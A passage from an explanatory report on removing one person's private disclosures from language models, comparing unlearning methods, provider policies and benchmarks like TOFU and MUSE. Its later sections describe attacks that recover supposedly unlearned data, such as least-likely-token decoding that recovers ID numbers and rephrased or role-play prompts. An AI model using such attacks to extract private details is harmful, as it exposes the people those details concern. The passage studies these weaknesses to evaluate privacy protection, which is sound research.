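Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

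$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^\beta}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W = 1$ and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model, $W$ shrinks towards zero. The table shows this for a single memorised digit with a starting probability of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$.

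| Current probability of the digit | Downward push, gradient ascent | Downward push, NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on text the model has already stopped producing, and these unnecessary updates damage the rest of the model. NPO makes only small updates on such text. For a simple model that chooses between two labels, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. Under NPO, the weights therefore move about as far between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. A smaller $\beta$ makes the updates shrink more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

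Large language models don't satisfy the assumptions of the proof, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried, only NPO with a retain term made the model meaningfully forget 20 of the 200 authors while keeping most of its other abilities.

Experiments in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) indicate that NPO's gentler push removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does. NPO can also seriously damage knowledge the model is supposed to keep. In a book-unlearning test reported in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), it lowered a model's score on that knowledge from 69 to 24. SimNPO, a simplified version that drops the comparison with the original model, kept the score at 60 but left more of the targeted text in place.

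### Changing the model's insides

The methods so far act on the probabilities of words, and training then changes whichever weights affect those probabilities. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) targets the model's internal values directly. The developer picks a layer and a random direction $u$. Training pushes the layer's values for forget-set text towards a large multiple $c$ of that direction, and holds its values for retain-set text where they were:

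$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's output. If it works, a prompt that resembles Mara's chat sends scrambled values to the later layers, which can't turn them into her number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, compared 19 methods on private details from the Enron emails and invented biographies. RMU resisted recovery better than methods that change the output probabilities, but did more harm to the model's general abilities.

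Another family edits the weights by subtraction. To build a *task vector*, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, which gives weights $\theta_F$, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_F - \theta_0).$$

The method first trains the model further, so that it memorises Mara's chat more thoroughly than the original did. If this extra training moves one weight from 0.500 to 0.503, subtracting the change from the original weight with $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.497.

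UNLEARN, a method by Lizzo and Heck, subtracts more selectively. It trains one layer at a time on the text to be removed, with the other layers frozen, and restricts each layer's change to a small number of directions. It then separates out the directions that similar tasks need and subtracts only the rest. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) proposes removing whole neurons that leak private data in fine-tuned models.

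All of these edits would do less damage if they changed only the weights that hold the disclosure. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a test of how precisely a method targets those weights, which the model's answers can't reveal. The test uses models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights that have memorised details of invented people.

### The strongest methods of 2026

Several recent methods try to protect the rest of the model by geometry. They estimate which directions in the weights, or in the model's internal values, matter for what the model should keep, and remove those directions from the forgetting step. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and $g$ is the step, the basic operation is

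$$g' = g - UU^{\top}g.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the retained knowledge depends only on the first. Protecting that knowledge changes a forgetting step of $(-0.3, -0.4)$ to $(0, -0.4)$, so any part of the disclosure that depends on the first weight remains.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applies a projection method to models trained on the TOFU author profiles. In its tests, the edited models were more similar to retrained models, and repeated less of the removed answers, than models edited with competing methods.

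*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) deals with a situation closer to a provider's, in which deletion requests keep arriving. The general-ability score of a Llama model with about a billion weights fell from 0.584 after the first request to 0.496 after the fifth under plain NPO, and from 0.575 to 0.532 with the projection. A second model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.456 under plain NPO and from 0.614 to 0.571 with the projection. With the projection, both models scored a little lower than under plain NPO after the first request but higher from the third. But both were still losing ability after five requests, and a large provider could receive thousands. *FIT to Forget* (2026) also considers an attacker who sends many deletion requests to degrade a model.

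UNLEARN was the only one of seven methods to meet the TOFU benchmark's criterion for resembling a retrained model when its developers compared them on Llama 3. Its general-ability score fell from 0.623 to 0.605, while NPO's fell to 0.230 and gradient ascent's fell to zero. These papers start from different models and tune the competing methods differently, so we can't tell from their results which method is best.

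### Leaving the weights alone

A chatbot includes a model, instructions the user doesn't see, a procedure for choosing each token, and filters on inputs and outputs. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025) notes in a roundtable report that machine unlearning, broadly defined, can act on any of these parts.

In *in-context unlearning*, the provider puts examples in front of the user's question, including the sensitive question with a wrong answer. A related method learns a short sequence of numbers, called a "soft prompt", that steers the model away from the material. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on the TOFU authors in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* and found that they stopped working almost entirely as the number of facts to suppress grew. In-context unlearning also requires putting the protected facts in the prompt, which has limited room.

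Other methods change how the system chooses tokens. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes one called ULD, which trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the rest. The system then subtracts the assistant's score for each token, multiplied by a setting $\kappa$, from the main model's:

$$s(v) = s_{\text{main}}(v) - \kappa\,s_{\text{assistant}}(v).$$

Suppose the main model gives the next digit of Mara's number a score of 6 and every other digit 2, while the assistant gives the correct digit 5 and the others 1. With $\kappa = 1$, every digit ends up with a score of 1, so the correct one no longer stands out. In the ULD paper's own tests, the method came very close to matching a retrained model. But the provider has to build and keep a second model trained to reproduce Mara's secret.

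The crudest option is an output filter, which checks each reply against a list and blocks or rewrites any match. All these methods leave the original weights intact, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, the information is still in them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the added parts. If a company never releases its weights, a filter may still protect Mara from ordinary users.

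### Removing Mara's disclosure two ways

To use the filter, Mara must give the provider her phone number, and the provider must store it, so a company that has just deleted her number from one system now keeps it in another. The filter's list needs careful protection because it consists entirely of things people want hidden. Scrambling the entries with a standard one-way code would help little on its own, because a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers.

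The provider can turn the filter on or off immediately. The filter is most likely to cause problems for Mara herself, since it may block the reply if she later asks the chatbot to put her number on a CV. Her relapse is harder to filter, because a rule that blocks "Mara" near "relapse" would miss paraphrases and would also stop the chatbot from discussing a novel in which a character called Mara relapses. Another model could check whether each reply reveals the secret, but that model would also need access to the secret.

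To apply NPO with a retain term, the provider needs a forget set, and the natural choice is the text Mara wants removed. If the provider has already erased her chat, she would have to type it again, and the provider would have to keep a copy at least until the unlearning was finished. *Less is More* (2026) proposes a method that aims to reduce how much of the data the provider must see.

One sentence may not be enough either. The provider would probably also want reworded versions and any turn-by-turn copies it made for training. It might also have to find text it doesn't know about, such as the sister's chat. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a request can concern a fact whose source records nobody has identified.

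NPO then lowers the probability of each digit of Mara's number after the words that led up to it. If the model had memorised the number, this is the intended effect. If it hadn't, each digit started at about 0.1, and NPO still begins at full strength, because its strength depends on how far a probability has fallen, not how high it was. Her digits would become less likely than the others, whereas a retrained model would give them all about the same probability. The attempt to erase her number could therefore leave a trace of it that wasn't there before. Hu and colleagues recovered postcodes from a similar trace, although it was left by gradient ascent, not NPO. A provider should therefore measure whether the model has memorised a disclosure before trying to remove it.

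Unlearning one detail may also weaken a model's memory of seemingly unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues removed some private details from a model and checked which others faded. Details tended to fade more if they had pulled the model's weights in directions similar to those of the removed details, with a correlation of 0.73. Whether the people concerned had emailed each other made no difference. Unlearning Mara's number might therefore weaken the model's memory of a stranger's number, which would do little harm. It might also weaken its memory of a helpline's number, which could matter a great deal to someone who has relapsed.

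In Mara's case, the forget set would include a sentence like "after four years sober I relapsed, and my sister doesn't know". Thousands of other people have written similar sentences, and the model needs to understand them. If unlearning makes "relapsed" improbable in that context, the chatbot may become worse at helping people in Mara's position. A retain set of other people's relapse conversations would limit this, but the provider would have to train on those private disclosures again. *SHRED* (2026) describes a method that needs no retain set.

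The provider could target only the link between Mara and her relapse by using questions such as "Has Mara relapsed?" as prompts. This would leave most other conversations unaffected, but the rest of what she wrote would remain in the model without her name attached.

### What providers do

In their help pages on privacy requests, OpenAI and Anthropic offer to deal with a deployed model's answers, but neither claims to edit the model's weights to remove one person's data.

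According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people covered by some privacy laws can ask the company to stop certain information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether it does this with a filter, further training or something else. In *Privacy designed with intelligence*, it similarly offers to remove verifiable personal data from "model outputs". Apart from these individual requests, OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for private information about individuals, according to *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. This training is closer to teaching a model to answer "I don't know" than to removing information from it.

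Mara would struggle to use OpenAI's removal form, which asks for proof of identity, the details to be removed, a reason and links to the ChatGPT conversations in which they appear. She would first have to get ChatGPT to output her secret, which it probably won't do on request even if the model has memorised it. OpenAI designed the process mainly for facts that appear many times on the public internet. It weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, but these would be weak reasons to refuse to remove details of a private person's relapse.

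Anthropic has a similar process for personal data in training material. It asks for a screenshot of the offending response, the prompt and other details, and warns that its ability to find a particular person's data is limited. It also says it uses techniques to make Claude less likely to reproduce training data, but does not name them.

Companies can promise more about future models. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes unlearning from "prospective exclusion", which means leaving a person's record out of every later training run. Anthropic's promise to keep deleted chats out of future training is an example of prospective exclusion. The IAPP notes that regulators have not yet tested the position that exclusion is enough. Exclusion doesn't change models that have already trained on Mara's chat. Her disclosure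 could even outlast those models if the company builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, because the new model would start from weights that her chat helped shape.

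## Do benchmark scores show that personal information is gone?

Researchers usually compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. After unlearning, a model should do badly on questions about the removed material and well on the rest. A provider that had edited its model to remove Mara's disclosure would probably cite these scores as evidence that it was gone.

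### Two hundred invented authors

To build TOFU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, covering details such as birthplace, genre, awards and parents' jobs. They specified many of the details in advance because, in an early draft, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "whispers" and "echoes". Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark.

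The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs, until its answers matched the written ones almost word for word. The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the fictitious authors from the model. Fine-tuning on so little text takes little compute, so the researchers could also train a reference model on only the authors to be kept. Comparing the unlearned model with this reference tests retraining equivalence on a small scale.

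The comparison uses a *truth ratio*. For each question $q$ about a removed author, the researchers take a reworded correct answer $\tilde{a}$ and a set $A$ of five wrong answers written in the same style. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}\in A} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so that long answers aren't penalised. Suppose the question is which genre an author writes in. If the model gives the correct answer 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, $R$ is 0.5. A model that has never come across the author should find them about equally likely, which puts $R$ near 1.

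The researchers then compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value $x$, the test finds the share of each model's ratios that fall below $x$. Its statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. If 60% of one model's ratios and 53% of the other's are below 0.8, and the difference is no larger anywhere else, $D$ is 0.07. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the formula in the TOFU paper reduces to

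$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2},$$

with a maximum of 1. The $p$-value, which TOFU calls *forget quality*, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

TOFU also measures general ability, or *model utility*, by taking the harmonic mean of nine scores from questions about real authors, world facts and the remaining invented authors. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one score is poor. For example, eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.01 give about 0.08.

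### Reading one results table

The table gives some of the results that Lizzo and Heck published in October 2026 for Llama 3. The task was to forget 20 authors (400 questions), and a method passed if $p$ was above 0.1. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from their $p$-values with the formula above.

| Llama 3 model | General ability | $p$-value | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
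| Before unlearning | 0.623 | $2.4 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | $1.4 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.587 | $2.8 \times 10^{-25}$ | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| FLAT | 0.610 | 0.084 | 0.09 |
| UNLEARN | 0.605 | 0.257 | 0.07 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's general ability and still failed the forgetting test. The test's $p$-value was lower after unlearning than before, so the model had become less like the reference. This may be because gradient ascent made the correct answers far less likely than the wrong ones, which the test also counts as a difference.

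However, a badly damaged model can also score well on forget quality. Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities, which would make its truth ratios match the reference model's. A forget-quality score therefore means little without the model's general-ability score.

A method passes this test when the test fails to find a difference, so a higher threshold is stricter. UNLEARN passes with a $p$-value of 0.257. But at the more common threshold of 0.05, which Maini and colleagues used, FLAT, a competing training method, would also have passed, with slightly better general ability.

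Passing the test is weak evidence that two models match. A low $p$-value is good evidence that they differ, but a high one may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect the difference. With 400 questions, any $D$ below about 0.09 passes. With 40 questions, the number for two authors, the limit is about 0.27. If UNLEARN's difference of 0.07 stayed the same over 4,000 questions, $p$ would be about two in a billion and the method would fail.

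This matters most when one person asks for their information to be removed. TOFU has 20 questions per author, and with so few, any difference up to about 0.39 passes. The Llama 3 model had a difference of 0.29 before any unlearning. If the difference were the same for one author's questions, that model would pass with a $p$-value of about 0.36, higher than UNLEARN's.

When Maini and colleagues compared reference models that had never seen the removed authors, the $p$-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. UNLEARN's 0.257 is much lower, but the comparisons used at most 200 questions, which makes high $p$-values easier to get. A better test would set a difference small enough to ignore and check whether the data rule out anything larger. That would require choosing the tolerance $\tau$, which the definition of approximate unlearning leaves open.

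A score also depends on how the researchers ran the method. Gupta and colleagues applied NPO to a smaller Llama 3.2 model, again with 400 questions, and got a $p$-value of 0.94, whereas Lizzo and Heck got 0.029. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested 234 unlearned models that handle images and text, and found that very strong updates could reverse the ranking of methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, lists the lack of a common standard as an obstacle to comparing results.

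### News articles, novels and famous people

TOFU tests only questions and answers. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books and set six criteria. Three of them reflect what the person asking for removal would want:

1. *No verbatim memorisation*: given the start of a removed text, the model doesn't continue it in the original words.
2. *No knowledge memorisation*: the model can't answer questions about the text.
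3. *No privacy leakage*: nobody can tell that the text was in the training data.

The other three reflect what the company would want:

4. *Utility preservation*: the model still performs well on related material that it should keep.
5. *Scalability*: the method still works when there is much more to remove.
6. *Sustainability*: the method still works as requests arrive one after another.

The first criterion suits Mara's phone number, and the second suits her story. The third would catch damage that the first two miss. Its score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

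$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Here AUC is roughly how often the model assigns a lower probability to a removed text than to a text it never trained on. A retrained model should score about 0.5. If the unlearned model scores 0.9, PrivLeak is 0.8, which means the model assigns abnormally low probabilities to removed texts. A strongly negative PrivLeak means those probabilities are still too high. If a provider made the digits of Mara's number less probable than all the others, a test of this kind could reveal that someone had asked for their removal.

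Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced both kinds of memorisation to some extent, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. The methods often damaged the model's other abilities, and they worked poorly when there was more to remove or when removal requests were repeated.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real people. It uses the 200 famous people whose Wikipedia pages have the most views, including Stephen King, because mainstream models have already learned about them and need no extra training. The benchmark gives only each person's name, so a developer has to produce the text to remove, for instance by having the model write about the person. The 13,131 test questions include fill-in-the-blank sentences and questions phrased to get round the unlearning, such as role-play requests. Another 11,379 questions test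 knowledge of related people and things that the model should keep. Unlearned models revealed more in response to fill-in-the-blank sentences and questions phrased to get round the unlearning than to plain questions, and they lost some of the related knowledge.

RWKU resembles Mara's case in that the text to be removed is unavailable, as it would be to a provider that has erased her chat. The cases differ in that a model has learned about Stephen King from a vast number of documents and about Mara from one. Maini and colleagues question what it would mean to forget people who appear everywhere, and expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for documents that are rare in the training data.

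*LUME* (2025) covers personally identifiable information (PII), which its developers say earlier benchmarks had left out. It includes invented biographies containing PII, invented short novels, and biographies of real people. It tests whole documents as well as questions, and checks for membership inference. None of the methods tried removed the sensitive material without a large loss of general ability. Hu and colleagues, who built their own test with invented postcodes, argue that benchmarks like TOFU aren't enough to test the removal of private details, because these behave so differently from general knowledge.

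TOFU is still in regular use in 2026. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a standard testbed. Lizzo and Heck used it this year, as did Gupta and colleagues, who also applied MUSE's privacy-leakage score to TOFU's author profiles. Lizzo and Heck still list RWKU among the representative benchmarks. WMDP, which tests the removal of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, received a major extension in August 2026.

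### Asking a different question

Benchmarks test removed and retained material separately, but people often ask about both at once. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a removed author and one about an author the model should remember. A model retrained without the removed authors got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to refuse questions about removed authors refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about removed material, did not flag the prompt and answered both questions correctly. Joining questions degraded gradient ascent's performance less, but its answers were worse to begin with.

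Mara's sister could easily ask two things at once, such as whether Mara has relapsed and how to find a local support group. The usual scores would not show whether a model exposed Mara by answering both parts or left her sister without help by refusing both.

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can get a nearly perfect score without changing the model. Almost every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name, so they wrote a filter that searched for the names of removed authors and replaced the reply with a refusal. It blocked every question about the removed authors in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, missing one question-answer pair that gave only a surname, and it blocked nothing it should have let through. A question about "my sister, the one who quit drinking four years ago" would get past such a filter because it contains no name.

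Their third experiment, on WMDP, took multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be removed. The right option was still there, and the original model generally scored slightly higher on the changed questions. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal values for unwanted topics, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. If unlearning had caused the same kind of reaction to the word "relapsed", the model might do badly on any question containing it.

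Rewording a question can also bring back answers that a model seemed to have lost. Gupta and colleagues tested four unlearned models, three of which had forget-quality scores above 0.91. They had another model rewrite each question in eight ways until it drew out the answer or the attempts ran out. Some versions claimed to come from an authority, and others asked for a hypothetical answer. On average, between 73% and 84% of the final replies counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

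Those rates are probably too high. A reply counted as a leak if a judge model scored it above 0.2 out of 1, and a person who checked ten of its decisions disagreed with three. In two of those, the reply was plausible but wrong. The researchers' main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. A model never trained on the authors would also get some questions right, and without its leak rate for comparison, nobody can tell how much the unlearned models remembered.

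Khan and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in multiple-choice questions that models had been trained to forget. The unlearned models answered 25% of the reordered questions correctly, compared with 6% for a reference model that had never trained on them. The comparison with the reference model makes this stronger evidence that some of the knowledge survived.

### Tests that teach or suggest the answer

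Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had helped to create the TOFU benchmark, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that tests can overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten. They turned TOFU's facts into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on the remaining questions, although these were about people it had never been trained on.

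A correct answer about an author whose information was removed doesn't prove that the model still has the information. GPT-4 invented the authors separately, so knowing about one shouldn't help with another, but the model may have learned patterns in how GPT-4 invents people or writes right and wrong options. The problem is worse with real people, because facts about a person can often be inferred from other facts.

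The wording of a test can also give away the answers. In one common test, a program searches for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. Feng and colleagues estimated that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the correct answers it produced on a biology test. In principle, the string could contain the answers. To check, they optimised a string on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the test. Giving that string to the original model, which had not memorised the test, raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

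They also found that the result depends on how the test scores an answer. They looked for the shortest prompt that would make a model give the right answer, before and after unlearning with RMU and NPO. If the model only had to prefer the correct letter among the options, both methods seemed to have little effect. If the correct letter had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both seemed to work well. If the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the number of successes but NPO increased it.

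Feng and colleagues propose that tests should add as little information as possible and match how people will use the model. By the second standard, multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether Mara's secret has been removed, because people asking a chatbot about her won't list four possible versions of it.

Word-overlap scores can fall even when a model still reveals the private fact. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the question was which language an invented author usually wrote in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word-overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the private fact, "English". A model could reveal most of Mara's story in the same way, with a single word such as "relapsed".

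### The same fact in another language

In their earlier study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers judged that at least 93% of the sampled translations in each version preserved the facts. Of the methods tested, only UNLEARN passed the forgetting test in a language other than the one used for unlearning.

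The results depended heavily on the language used for unlearning. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 narrowly failed in Hindi script ($p = 0.04$, a difference of about 0.10) and passed in Hindi written in Latin letters ($p = 0.17$, a difference of about 0.08). After unlearning in Hindi, it failed much more clearly, with $p$-values of 0.002 in English and less than one in a million in Italian. Lizzo and Heck suggest that English dominates the models' training data, which would help to explain why unlearning carries over better from English to other languages than from other languages to English.

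Unlearning in several languages at once improved forgetting in every language the researchers left out. A provider might therefore need translations of Mara's chat as well as rewordings. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends unlearning in many languages at once.

Gupta and colleagues found a much smaller problem. They translated 40 questions about removed authors into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 3%, counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. However, a reply counted only if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so a correct reply in Arabic could have scored zero against an English reference. The study by Lizzo and Heck may instead overstate the problem, since a failed statistical test doesn't show that anyone could get a fact out. The two studies leave uncertain how much a question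 in another language would reveal.

### Questions close to the forgotten topic

A benchmark can also miss damage to knowledge the model should have kept if its questions about that knowledge are too far from the forgotten subject. WMDP checks general ability with questions on many school and university subjects, few of which are close to the removed material. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) had a model write safe, expert-level questions close to the dangerous ones, 100 each for biology and cybersecurity.

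Unlearning with RMU barely changed one model's general score, which fell from 0.587 to 0.576, but cut its accuracy on the neighbouring biology questions from 98% to 47%. Llama 3's accuracy on those questions fell further, from 100% to 26%. Its general score also fell substantially, from 0.60 to 0.40, so the standard test would have revealed some of the damage. An expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones, and the models' near-perfect scores before unlearning suggest that the questions were easy for them.

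Diamant and colleagues studied hazardous knowledge, so the size of the effect may differ for personal data. The gap in the test is more likely to carry over. In Mara's case, the closest safe questions would be about relapse, sobriety and telling a relative, and a benchmark that asked about capital cities instead would miss any damage to the model's answers on those topics.

### What the benchmark makers changed

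The benchmarks' creators had warned about many of the limits. The TOFU paper discusses gibberish that passes the forgetting test, the artificial training and the lack of real requests. Thaker and colleagues complain that most later papers cite the benchmarks as measures of success without repeating these warnings. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they examined, 82% used separate questions for forgotten and retained material.

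Three of TOFU's creators helped revise the benchmark in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which puts TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one maintained software collection so that researchers can run the same methods and scores on all three. The original TOFU and MUSE pages now direct users to it. It does not cover RWKU or LUME.

To test the scores themselves, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts that TOFU asks models to forget, in varied forms, and 30 on similar text without those facts. A good score should rank models in the first group above those in the second. Word overlap did so in 79% of comparisons between one model from each group, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also checked whether scores stayed reliable after someone compressed or retrained an unlearned model, which is a separate question from what its answers reveal.

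This makes comparisons fairer and exposes weak measures. The questions Thaker and colleagues raised about joined prompts and name filters are harder to settle with better software, because they depend on what the benchmark tests.

### How closely does a drilled biography resemble Mara's chat?

Benchmarks of this kind depend on the model knowing the facts well before unlearning. In TOFU, a model sees 100 training examples about each author (20 questions, five times each), and the loss covers the answers that contain the facts. Mara mentioned her relapse once, in a message that the loss may not have covered. Khan and colleagues argue that researchers should confirm that a model has memorised the material before they score its removal, and one existing benchmark narrowly failed their check. Mara's chat would probably fail it too. A good forgetting score would then not show that anything had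 been removed, because the model would have scored well before unlearning.

It may also matter when a model learns a fact. Models learn TOFU's invented author profiles in a short burst at the end of training, while Mara's chat might have entered during pre-training, followed by a great deal of other text. Lizzo and Heck say that their results on invented facts may not hold for real personal information from pre-training. Khan and colleagues defend using facts added by fine-tuning because training a matching reference model is otherwise impractical, and Maini and colleagues chose such facts for the same reason.

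TOFU also simplifies the request. The test supplies every example to be removed, whereas a provider might not find the sister's chat. Its fictional authors were invented separately, while Mara's disclosure is partly about her sister. The model also has to forget a person completely. Maini and colleagues leave for later work the removal of one fact about someone the model should otherwise remember, which Mara would need if she also had a public career.

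Benchmark conditions most closely resemble those of a small service that fine-tunes its own model on users' conversations for several epochs. If the sobriety app made a training example from each turn of Mara's chat and included the earlier turns each time, the model might see her message dozens of times, late in training and with few other texts around it. A TOFU-style result would then be a reasonable guide to whether a method could weaken the model's recall of her phone number, provided the test had enough questions to detect a failure. It would be a poorer guide to whether the method could weaken recall of her relapse. TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and LUME are built from biographies, news, novels and facts about celebrities, and none of them tests whether a method can remove something a user confided to a chatbot.

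## Can unlearned information be recovered from the model?

Benchmarks mostly test an edited model by asking it questions, but anyone with the model's weights can also read the score it gives to every possible next token, train it further, store its weights less precisely, or study its internal values. Suppose the sobriety app fine-tuned a model on Mara's chat, edited it to remove her phone number, and published the weights. Even if the model no longer gives her number when asked, someone with the weights may still be able to recover it.

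### Choosing the least likely answer

The closest experiment to this case is an August 2026 study by Hu and colleagues. They gave each of 400 invented people a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four rewordings of each question made 6,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights on the pairs for 30 epochs, until it reproduced every answer word for word. They then used five methods to remove postcodes or insurance numbers for five people, and years of birth or blood types for 20.

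For the attack, they gave the model a question and the start of its answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". A chatbot would normally continue with a likely token. Their method, *restricted inverse greedy decoding*, picks the least likely token from those that could be correct:

$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \in \tilde{V}_t} p_\theta(v \mid q, v_{<t}).$$

Here $q$ is the question with the start of the answer, $v_{<t}$ is the string of characters chosen so far, and $\tilde{V}_t$ is the set of allowed tokens. Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so $\tilde{V}_t$ contains only letters at the first position and only digits at the second. Without this restriction, the least likely token could be any rare fragment in the model's vocabulary.

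The attack works because gradient ascent keeps lowering the correct token's probability long after the model has stopped producing it. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and each of the other nine about 0.001. After gradient ascent, the correct digit might have a probability of one in a billion and the others about 0.11 each, so the correct digit can be identified as the least likely one. When asked about Emma Brown's insurance number, the unlearned DeepSeek model answered with a string of 3s, but the least likely digits were 185061322, her full number.

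The 97% recovery rate for postcodes was measured after unlearning by gradient ascent with KL regularisation. It counts correct characters, not whole postcodes, and is based on 20 questions about five people, so it is less precise than it looks. The table gives results for two other details, scored from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (the largest error the scale allows). For years of birth, the score is the error in years divided by 20. For insurance numbers, it is the number of single-digit edits needed to correct the answer, divided by nine.

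| Unlearning method | Year of birth, asked directly | Year of birth, under attack | Insurance number, asked directly | Insurance number, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

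Preference optimisation teaches a model to refuse without making the private answer less likely, so for that method the researchers picked the *most* likely allowed token instead of the least likely. This recovered nine out of ten blood types and gave years of birth with an average error of about seven months. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, it recovered only six out of ten blood types. For NPO, the table also shows results from picking the most likely allowed token, since picking the least likely did no better.

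Some of these results are weaker than they seem. The years ran from 1975 to 2005, so random guesses would score about 0.49, and the attack on gradient difference, at 0.44, barely beat guessing. For years of birth, NPO's 0.50 is closer to the right result than gradient ascent's 1.00, because a model retrained without the data would also name a plausible year. Hu and colleagues instead read NPO's score as poor forgetting.

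NPO left a faint trace of the true postcode. The researchers listed the model's most probable postcodes and took the one closest to the truth. With ten or more entries, it was closer than the best of the same number of random guesses. But an attacker wouldn't know which entry was closest.

The attack recovered nothing from a model retrained without the removed details. For the edited models, longer unlearning could make the problem worse. As gradient difference continued, direct answers became less accurate while the least likely answers became more accurate. Very large training steps stopped the attack from working but badly damaged the model's recall of details it was supposed to keep.

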